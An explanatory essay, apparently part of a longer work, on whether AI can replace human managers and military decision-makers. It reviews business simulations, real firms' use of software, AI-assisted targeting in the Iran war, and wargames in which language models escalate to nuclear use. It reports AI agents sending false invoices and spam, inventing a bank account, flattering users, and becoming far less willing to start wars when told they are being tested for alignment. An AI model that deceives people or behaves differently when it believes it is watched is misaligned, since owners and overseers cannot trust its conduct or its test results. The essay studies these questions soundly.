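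Competitors make the job harder by raising customers' expectations, partly in response to the company's own improvements. When the researchers removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the start of each simulated week, the software also erased the agent's record of its past actions, leaving only a file of the agent's own notes.

In the current results, three of 16 models ended their best run with more than their starting $1 million. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. Each model had three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. A simple program that followed fixed rules and used no language model finished with $15.8 million.

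The best runs make the models look more dependable than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. A model with a one-in-three chance of surviving each run will survive at least one of three runs about 70 per cent of the time. Because the researchers used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, for every run, the differences between runs must have come largely from the model's own choices.

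How much the risk of bankruptcy matters depends on who owns the company. GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs ended with an average of about $3.8 million, almost four times the starting cash. An investor with a hundred such companies could accept two bankruptcies in three for that average, but the owner of a single company probably could not. However, three runs are too few to estimate either the average or the risk with any confidence.

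### Why the fixed rules won

The winning program charged $12, $25 or $55 a month for its three plans and never changed these prices. It focused on one group of customers. It spent $6,000 a day improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them, but stopped this spending if cash fell to $100,000. Each week it adjusted computing capacity to recent use. It did no market research and never negotiated with a large customer.

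The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed and reported the best one, so the program benefited from hindsight. They also let it advertise on the channel that the simulator's own table listed as most effective, which is information a real company would not have. The models had to work out the best channel from past sales.

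Even so, the result points to a weakness in the models. They could write code that forecast cancellations and cash several weeks ahead, but none chose one group of customers and invested steadily in it, though nothing prevented them from doing so. Fable 5 came closest, aiming 88 per cent of its development spending at particular groups, compared with 11 per cent for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Claude Opus 4.7 was too cautious. It cut spending early and protected its cash, which kept its best run from going bankrupt but left only about $71,000.

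The result also suggests that the simulated market is more stable than it looks. A company that ignored nearly all changes in tastes, competing products and the economy did better than every company that tried to respond to them. In a real market, a fixed price list might fail as soon as a rival halved its prices. Because sticking to a good plan works so well in the simulator, its results may understate the ability of a manager whose main strength is noticing when a plan no longer works.

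The researchers' very rough estimate is that a company could have finished with $2.2 billion, about 140 times as much as the fixed-rule program earned. The estimate assumes the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices they would pay, then subtracts about half for delays and other friction. Nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes near it. If the estimate is roughly right, the models and the program both managed the company poorly, and the difference between their results is small compared with what either missed.

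The scores have also changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the first version, from June 2026, only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished above the starting balance. The Decoder later reported that three models beat the fixed rules, but none do in the current version.

| | Best run, as The Decoder reported it | Best run, current version | Bankrupt runs, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
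| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed rules | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |

GPT-5.5 went from beating the program comfortably to losing nearly all its money. The surrounding software can also have a large effect. When the researchers ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside popular coding tools instead of their own simple set-up, both acted less often and earned less. To find out whether a model could replace its managers, a company would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

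No human managers played the simulation, so we can't tell from it whether people are obsolete in this job. But a model would be much cheaper. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, while a founder on a salary of $80,000 would cost the company about $110,000 over 500 days, or 11 per cent of its starting cash. At a start-up, though not at a large corporation, saving that much can determine how long the money lasts.

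### Finance professionals against models

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) included human participants. In its simulation, the player manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the player either closes the books to get an accurate picture of the company, tries to raise money, or waits. Running out of cash ends the game with a score of zero.

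Two finance professionals, with more than eight and more than 14 years' experience, survived and scored an average of $152.2 million. The best of 11 models, the small Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $78.8 million and survived four of its five runs. Models survived only about one in six runs overall, and five of them, including GPT-5.4, survived none.

The timing of fundraising explains many of the failures. Investors may refuse a request for money, and if they agree, the money arrives after a random delay of one to six months. Suppose a company has enough cash for three months and a 60 per cent chance that investors agree. The money arrives within three months in half of those cases, so the company has a 30 per cent chance of being rescued. The professionals raised most of their money in the first 20 months, while conditions were good. Most models did not, and ran out of cash around months 40 to 60,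 when the simulated economy worsened.

The models made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 studied the company in the first month, then waited in 99 per cent of months until the cash ran out. The large Qwen3.5-397B kept making optimistic forecasts but never closed the books to check them. A smaller Qwen model behaved more like the professionals and scored almost five times as much as the large one. Neither mistake reflects a lack of financial knowledge, and better instructions might fix both.

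The professionals' lead in the score is less impressive than it looks. The final score is:

5 × (revenue in the last 12 months) + cash − $5,000 × (number of times the player requested information)

Cash made up nine-tenths of the professionals' score. They had raised $207 million from investors and lenders, and finished with $137 million. The formula counts that cash in full but does not subtract outstanding debt or the share of the company that new investors received. A player can therefore score well by raising a lot of money and keeping it, without building a valuable business, so survival is a more meaningful result than the score.

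Two people are also a very small sample. If half of all finance professionals would survive the simulation, two chosen at random would both survive a quarter of the time. The spread in the results implies that one borrowed about $150 million and the other almost nothing, so their strategies differed. Han and colleagues had two experts with the same lengths of experience as these participants check the simulator's financial logic. If these were the same two people, they had more information about how the simulator worked than the models had.

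Still, this is the clearest case so far in which people made better business decisions than machines. It covers models from early 2026 or before, and does not show whether a professional working with a model would have done better than a professional alone.

### Smaller tests of management

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the Princeton simulation. The model receives conflicting advice from four simulated executives, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, and has to plan how to move money between the divisions of a large company.

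Across 13 scenarios, five small or older models scored between 64 and 74 out of 100. They were better at producing plans that obeyed the financial constraints (79 to 93) than at judging how bold to be (58 to 70). Some followed one adviser and neglected the rest, some made timid changes whenever the situation was unclear, and some forgot what the company had done in earlier rounds. Models that engaged more with the disagreements tended to act less decisively.

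A program scored the plans against ranges that Dai and colleagues considered acceptable. The scores therefore measure how well the models matched the researchers' idea of good strategy, not whether the plans would have made money. Each model tried each scenario once, and no people took part. Two of the weaker models did best on the scenarios meant to be hardest, but with so few scenarios, that is probably noise.

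Ordering stock is a simpler decision, and it has a known right answer. In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to order before knowing the demand, and unsold copies are worthless. If each copy costs c and sells for p, the seller earns the most on average by choosing the quantity q for which:

probability that demand is at most q = (p − c)/p

Suppose a copy costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The profit on each sale is 75% of the price, so the best order is 75% of 300, or 225. If a copy costs $9, the best order is only 75. In experiments, people order too few in the first case and too many in the second, so their orders are too close to the average demand of about 150. They also order more after a day of high sales, even though each day's demand is independent of the last.

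The 2025 paper *Large Language Newsvendor* found the same biases in language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model all ordered too little or too much in the same way as people, and chased demand more strongly. GPT-4o came close to the best orders, while GPT-4, which produced more elaborate reasoning, did worse. All three models are now old, and a company would calculate the order with the formula, which current models can do in a line of code. The biases are more worrying in decisions for which nobody has a formula, because an owner who replaced a biased manager with a model might get the same bias.

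### Improvement on the vending-machine simulation

The best record of progress comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated version of the office shop. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year, and the score is its average bank balance over five runs. The complications include dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Average final balance |
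|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

GPT-6 Astra earned about 60 per cent more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 earned only 2 per cent more than Opus 4.7, well within the variation between runs. All five models made money on average, whereas Claudius did not in its first month of selling from a real fridge.

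Success in one simulation does not predict success in another very well. Fable 5, which did best in Princeton's software company simulation, averaged only about $5,700 in the vending machine simulation, roughly half as much as Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 lost more than nine-tenths of its money when it ran the software company. A vending machine pays back quickly once the agent has found good products and suppliers. The software company has to lose money for weeks first, so a cautious style that works for the vending machine can ruin the company. Even Fable 5's most successful run was down to about $626,000 on day 30.

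These balances may also overstate what a real shop would earn, because the suppliers in Vending-Bench are played by a language model, not by wholesalers who want to be paid. According to The Decoder, the Princeton researchers worried that an agent could win better terms from the model with unrealistic promises.

### When companies let software decide

Companies have used software for narrower decisions for years, and some studies have compared its decisions with people's at real firms. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced an automated test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers could overrule the test, and those who did so more often hired workers who left sooner. On average, these managers reversed too many sound recommendations for their review to be worthwhile.

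Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers and were 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. In this study, the AI was better than the human interviewers at drawing out useful information.

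Pricing software can raise profits too, though not always by making better predictions. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that German petrol stations earned higher margins after they apparently adopted pricing algorithms, but only if they had local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. This suggests that the algorithms learned to avoid price wars, which benefits the owners at their customers' expense.

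Relying on software to commit capital has gone badly in at least one prominent case. The American property company Zillow bought thousands of houses to resell, relying heavily on software to estimate their future prices. It closed the house-buying business in November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by more than $300 million in one quarter, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive said that house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected. The software predated today's language models, but a better model would also have faced a market that changed while Zillow still owned the houses.

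The firms that succeeded used software for decisions they make thousands of times, such as whom to interview and what to charge for petrol, where mistakes do little harm and results arrive within months. None of them let it decide which business to be in.

### Would better systems have the same problems?

Supporters of the forecast can reply that these failures matter little because the forecast is about systems that automated AI researchers will build without people. GPT-5.5's bankruptcy is no more informative about those systems than an early chess program was about AlphaZero. Supporters can also argue that developers can find and fix faults such as an agent sleeping for 40 hours or inventing a bank account. Project Vend went from Claudius to a profitable second phase in less than a year, with people doing much of the research.

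The reply is right about the individual scores. The simulations also support its case, because they supply the verifiable feedback that real companies lack. An automated research workforce could run a simulated company millions of times and train a model on the results. But the same model did extremely well in one version of the Princeton simulation and extremely badly in another, and fixed rules beat every model in a market that was supposed to reward adaptation. A model trained this way might become excellent at exploiting one simulator and still fail in a real market. To find out, researchers could train a model in one simulator and test it in another built by different people. If its skills carried over between simulators and then to real shops, premise 3 would become much more plausible for business.

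A much more capable system would still face some obstacles. In Andon Labs' experiment, 15 businesses made 12 sales between them in three days. Even a very intelligent agent couldn't learn much about customers from 12 sales, though it might think of a cheaper way to attract more of them. New companies also have to earn the trust of customers, banks and websites, which takes time. These obstacles matter less if an AI takes over an established company that already has customers and years of sales data.

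Dishonesty could be harder to remove than incompetence. The agents that sent false invoices and spam had been told to make as much money as possible, and a more capable agent with the same goal might just be harder to catch. Sycophancy may be hard to remove too, because it comes partly from training models to give answers that people like. If fraud and needless discounts became rarer with each new generation of models, even when nobody was watching for them, that would support the forecaster's reply. If they stayed as common while profits rose, owners would have a reason to keep human review even of very profitable agents, as long as the reviewers could catch some of the fraud.

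The most useful evidence would come from a large chain of shops that let human managers run one group of shops, AI run a second, and AI with human review run a third. If yearly profits typically differ between shops by about 20 per cent, the chain would need about 250 shops in each group to detect a 5 per cent advantage. Large retailers have enough shops to do this. The results would show whether shop managers are obsolete, including whether their review of the AI's decisions is worth its cost.

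Nobody can run the same experiment on chief executives, because there are not 250 nearly identical large companies to assign at random. Skyfall AI, a start-up, plans a bolder but less informative test. It intends to buy a company, give an AI real authority over it and double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Even if the revenue doubles, nobody will know what a human chief executive would have achieved with the same company. Revenue is also a poor measure, since an agent that set prices as low as Claudius did could double it by selling at a loss.

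## How well do machines decide in war?

Evidence about how well machines decide in war comes from simulators, exercises and a few recent conflicts, because armed forces cannot run randomized experiments with real wars. The evidence varies greatly with the level of the decision. Steering a drone into a tank takes seconds, and the result is clear at once, but historians may argue for decades about whether a country should have gone to war.

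| Decision | What machines do today | When the result becomes clear | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming and engaging | Fly the last stretch of some drone attacks | Within seconds | A weapon, or the lives of people nearby |
| Choosing targets | List and rank targets, recommend weapons | Hours to months later | Hundreds of lives |
| Planning a campaign | Suggest options to staff officers | Weeks to years later | A lost campaign |
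| Fighting, escalating or stopping | Supply analysis, and play leaders in experiments | Years later, if ever | A lost war or a nuclear one |

### Aiming and engaging

The defence analyst Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes a contest in August 2020 between an AI program named Falco and an elite F-16 pilot. After the equivalent of about 12 years of training flights, Falco won all five simulated dogfights without taking a hit. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which real sensors would not always do. Still, machines can learn this kind of decision especially well, because a program can repeat a dogfight as often as its developers like and get a clear result each time.

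In Ukraine, according to Arquilla, one operator often guides several drones towards the fighting and identifies the targets, and AI then flies the final attack. AI also takes over when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Nobody can review its decisions at that point, so it is worth using if it flies better than a drone that nobody is steering, even if it flies worse than a skilled pilot.

Where the link holds, the case for human review depends largely on how much delay it causes. Suppose a machine picks the wrong object in 2 per cent of attacks, an operator who confirms each attack catches half of these errors, and the wait lets one target in five escape. Review then prevents a wrong strike in 1 per cent of attacks but loses about 20 per cent of the successful ones. Review is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than 20 times as much harm as a successful strike does good. That may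 well be true near a town but not over open sea, so whether the operator is obsolete could depend on where the attack takes place.

### Choosing targets

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir, to help choose targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how it works:

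1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. Commanders ask for targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, and the system ranks them by importance.
3. It recommends a unit to carry out each strike, a weapon and a direction of attack.
4. After the strike, it goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

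Before a strike, a human officer approves the recommendation or passes it on for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Arquilla puts the rate in the opening weeks at around 500 a day, and calculates that this left just under three minutes for each target. That assumes officers considered the targets one after another. If 50 officers were on duty at all times, one officer could have spent nearly two and a half hours on each target. Outsiders don't know how many people reviewed targets or for how long, so the daily total does not prove that review was a formality. The US Air Force has a goal of 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the same 50 officers would have only three minutes for each.

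Nobody has published Maven's error rate, or the error rate of analysts choosing targets in the same war without it. The White House said every target was a legitimate military target, while reporters found destroyed civilian buildings. Arquilla counts nearly two dozen schools and ten hospitals hit after the first day. Some of these may have stood near a real target, so the count does not show how often the system or its users picked the wrong building.

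*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses of the Maven software in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The increase does not by itself show that Maven was the cause, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time.

On a list of 13,000 targets, even a very low error rate could lead to many disasters. If one target in a thousand were a school that analysts had mistaken for a barracks, the list would include 13 schools.

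### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had since become a school.

Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Klare also cites a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review. The investigators blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). In October, the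 retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts could all be true, since a machine can recommend a target based on an old map and a person can approve it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the question of whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because the system is only one part of how US forces choose targets.

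The strike is evidence against having people approve a machine's recommendations without checking them against newer information. It does not show that the machine or the people would have done better alone. A fully automated system with the same map would probably have hit the school too. Analysts without Maven would also have started from the old map, though slower work might have given them more chances to notice the mistake. More time would have helped the reviewer only if someone had used it to look at a recent satellite image.

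US Central Command, which ran the war, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Giving AI more of the checking in response to a mistake involving AI may be sensible, because software could compare every building on a long list with its latest photograph. But if the checking works, human reviewers will have to catch errors that two machines have missed.

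### Planning a campaign

Arquilla's main criticism of the war is that faster targeting did not bring strategic success. The bombing failed to make Iran submit, which he sees as part of a long pattern. US aircraft flattened North Korean cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. The United States lost the Vietnam War despite dropping more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out against several weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after aircraft began to support local fighters. Choosing targets faster will not change this pattern if bombing a country's homeland rarely wins a war.

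Military officials judge the software much more favourably. The Pentagon's chief AI officer called Maven revolutionary because it combines the work of eight or nine systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). According to Klare, US military officials also value Maven's speed because it allowed constant strikes that kept Iran from rebuilding its forces.

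The officials and Arquilla could both be right, because the officials are describing how quickly US forces destroyed targets, while Arquilla is asking whether destroying them achieved the war's purpose. He is criticizing a strategy that people chose, so his criticism shows that better decisions about targets cannot make up for a bad plan, but not that a machine would have planned the war any worse. No one can rerun the war with slower targeting to see how much the speed contributed.

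There is little evidence on how well machines plan in war. War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, described a seminar there in which AI worked with students and faculty. It argued that AI could give planners a tireless adviser, so they wouldn't have to rely on options that exhausted staff officers put together in a hurry. But Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on more recent experiments at the same college, questions whether language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning in the near term.

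A wargame at Fort Benning in 2019 gave a clearer result, but for a narrower task. According to Arquilla, a small force that relied entirely on AI for reconnaissance soundly defeated a much larger one that relied on people. This was a single exercise, and finding the enemy is only part of planning a campaign. A planner must also guess how long the enemy will keep fighting and how it will respond, and a simulation can teach this only if its designers already understand the enemy fairly well.

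### Cheap prediction and orderly problems

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes people more important in war. They applied the economists' argument about prediction and judgment to armed forces. Easier prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, according to the summary in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*.

Whether a military task suits automation therefore depends on two things, the quality of the data and the clarity of the goal:

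- With good data and a clear goal, a machine can do the task alone. Arquilla says AI works extremely well at predicting when aircraft need repairs.
- With good data but a disputed goal, a machine can inform a person's decision. It might estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but not how many deaths the target justifies.
- With a clear goal but poor data, automation is tempting but dangerous. Everyone wants to detect a nuclear missile attack, but there has never been one to learn from.
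- With poor data and a disputed goal, as in the decision to start a war, people have to decide.

An enemy can turn a task that machines do well into one they do badly. Once it knows what the software looks for, it can hide its launchers, build decoys or send false signals, making last month's good data misleading.

Lindsay extended the argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), pointing out that successful commercial AI benefits from institutions that may be missing in war. A bank's fraud detector, for example, can rely on standard payment records, laws that define fraud, and customers who report it. These institutions make the problem orderly before the software is applied to it, but no such institutions govern relations between two armies trying to deceive each other.

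This explains much of the pattern so far. Automation has gone furthest in maintenance, logistics and the last seconds of a drone attack, where the task is fairly orderly. The Minab strike also fits, because an organisation had failed to keep its maps up to date. But Lindsay compares war with commerce, while obsolescence depends on whether machines decide better than people. Human commanders also have poor data and enemies who deceive them, so an AI that decided much worse in war than in banking could still decide better than a general.

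Goldfarb and Lindsay were also writing about AI that makes predictions. Current models can propose plans and learn some of what a person wants from examples, so a shortage of clear judgment may be less of an obstacle to replacing human decision-makers than it was in 2022. The shortage of data is a more lasting obstacle, unless future systems can learn about rare events from far fewer examples, as Cotra expects.

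### Doubting the data

A Soviet officer's decision in 1983 is the best-known example in favour of keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. On 26 September, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system was new, ground radar showed no missiles, and he thought a real attack would begin with hundreds. The satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, but his superiors would have had only minutes to respond if he had reported an attack.

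Petrov's reasoning can be written as a calculation, here with invented numbers. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm from the new system was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would mean a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles or fewer, while nearly all false alarms looked like that, the probability that such an alarm was real would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

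A computer could do this sum more reliably than a tired officer. The difficult part is knowing to do it, and finding the numbers when nobody has seen a nuclear missile attack and the system is too new to have a record of false alarms. The case therefore shows that whoever handles a warning must be able to doubt it, which a machine might also learn to do. But one success is little evidence of how reliably officers do this, and another officer might have reported an attack that night.

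Still, a reviewer like Petrov can be worth having even if he adds nothing for decades, because the one error he catches could have started a nuclear war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI would handle such decisions by having language models play national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of imaginary nations and had another model describe the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models. Neither experiment included human players, so they don't show whether human leaders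 would have been more restrained.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and had them play a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team recommended a response to the first confrontation, and another after an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times in each version.

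Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the two more capable models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than the experts to tell forces to hold fire unless fired upon, a cautious choice, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

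These results are weak evidence about whether the models or the experts decided better. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to imitate a team of people, and designed the game so that no action was best. A model that disagreed with the experts therefore imitated them poorly, but didn't necessarily make worse decisions.

A comparison of newer models with students has a similar limitation, because it did not measure whose choices were better, and students are not experienced leaders. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American students in four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six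 options, so random picks would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, which is roughly the models' rate in the second round. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in that round.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

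At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to the brink of a full nuclear strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulates accidents raised that to all-out nuclear war.

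The rules encouraged much of this. After each turn, the side with the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two. If a player chooses level *a* and the opponent level *b*, the player's gain is roughly:

k·(a − b)

Here k is a positive constant. A higher *a* gains more territory whatever the opponent does, and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the final score doesn't count dead civilians. Mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a player who launches it alone can win. Conceding in this game mostly loses territory, whereas a real leader might give up a border province to save the capital.

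The three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. Models may also favour nuclear weapons when another strategy would win sooner. In a different strategy game, described in *Age of LLM* (2026), 46 of 54 completed matches ended in a nuclear victory. Some of the game's rules had made conventional conquest harder, but after these were changed, 28 of 36 matches still ended in a nuclear victory. The few conventional victories took about 12 turns on average, compared with 19 for the nuclear ones.

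### Different questions, different answers

Arquilla takes Payne's results as evidence that AI has no moral abhorrence of nuclear war. A much larger experiment makes that view harder to defend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 151 situations involving nuclear policy, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

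GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments, and in Payne's it used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. Part of the difference between the results arises because Payne's figure counts whole games instead of single answers. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player who used nuclear weapons on a random 2 per cent of turns would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games. The rest probably comes from the setting, since the model had an opponent, a score and often a deadline in Payne's games, while Jensen and colleagues asked it for a single recommendation with nothing to win.

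Small changes to a question can also change how models answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model became less willing. The added sentence also changed which factor had the most influence on the ratings. Chance of success had been the top factor for 17 of the 20 models, but with the sentence, civilian casualties were the top factor for 12. A government that tested a model openly could therefore be misled about how the model would behave in a real crisis.

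Simulated crises are good at exposing unreliability. If a deadline or a single sentence changes a model's decision about war, a government has good reason not to rely on that model, even if the scenario is unrealistic. Simulations are much less useful for judging whether a model's decisions are good, because the designers decide what counts as winning and the simulated enemy may not behave like a real one. They also can't show that human leaders are safer unless people play the same games. Experienced leaders have not played Payne's games, and some of them might also use nuclear weapons under rules that reward escalation.

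### "Should not" and "cannot"

In 2024, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College made the case for machine strategists. They argued that people who say machines cannot make strategy often mean that machines should not. Someone may find it repugnant for software to send soldiers to their deaths. That is a serious objection to using the software, but it doesn't affect whether the software's plan would work, and a rival without such scruples might use the better plan.

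Arquilla's article shows how easily the two questions can be confused. He cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that AI would never achieve the insight and moral judgment of a conscious person, and treats Payne's games as support for this view. But if a game rewards the use of nuclear weapons, a model that uses them may lack moral judgment or may just be playing to win. Hill and Gerras are right that moral discomfort is not evidence of inability, but their argument doesn't settle how well machines decide. No experiment has yet shown a language model making better strategic decisions than experienced commanders.

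Leaders might come to depend on machines without settling either question. In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, imagines governments that get most of their strategy from AI while competing with others that do the same. He thinks leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, to hand over their decisions completely. But people already tend to pass tiring and uncertain thinking to AI, and leaders might be afraid to step in once events move at machine speed.

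Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several scenarios. The results suggested a future in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day. Even models that recognised the danger of escalation could slide towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal, since he used only a few scenarios and models. If he is right, a president could keep the formal authority to decide on war but have little control over the events that led to it.

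Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But such promises don't cover the advice those people receive. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. A careful leader could ask several times and treat differing answers as a warning, but one who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended it.

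## Would competition force a handover, and what could hold it back?

If keeping people in charge looks more dangerous, leaders might hand decisions to machines before anyone has shown that the machines decide better. Premise 4 of the forecast is that competition puts leaders in this position. Rivals may decide faster, AI-driven attacks may overwhelm human defenders, and people may cost more than machines. Premise 5 is that law, custom and cost will not prevent the handover.

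### Speed

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", when fighting becomes too fast for people to control and machines make the decisions.

Armed forces have already handed a small part of war over to machines. Since the 1980s, air and missile defence systems have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew facing several at once might not have time to respond. Once a person switches the mode on, the system fires without further human input. Armed forces have rarely used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries fired on their own side.

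Scharre expects machine control to spread over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight each other along a whole front. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually, but software could direct 10,000 drones at once. Commanders would then be like coaches on the sideline, able to change the general instructions but not to step in during play.

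Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. The answer depends partly on how long a decision can wait. Suppose an officer chooses the right response 90 per cent of the time but needs a minute, while a machine is right 60 per cent of the time and needs a second. The machine is the better choice if a missile will hit in 30 seconds, but not if the decision can wait an hour. Few decisions about starting a war or buying a company have to be made in seconds, though a rival's faster machines could shorten the time available.

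Scharre sees a legitimate case for AI in nuclear early warning, because quicker and more reliable detection would give leaders more of the few minutes they have to decide. But he wants people to control escalation. A soldier can follow an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and Scharre isn't sure that AI would understand the consequences as well as a soldier would.

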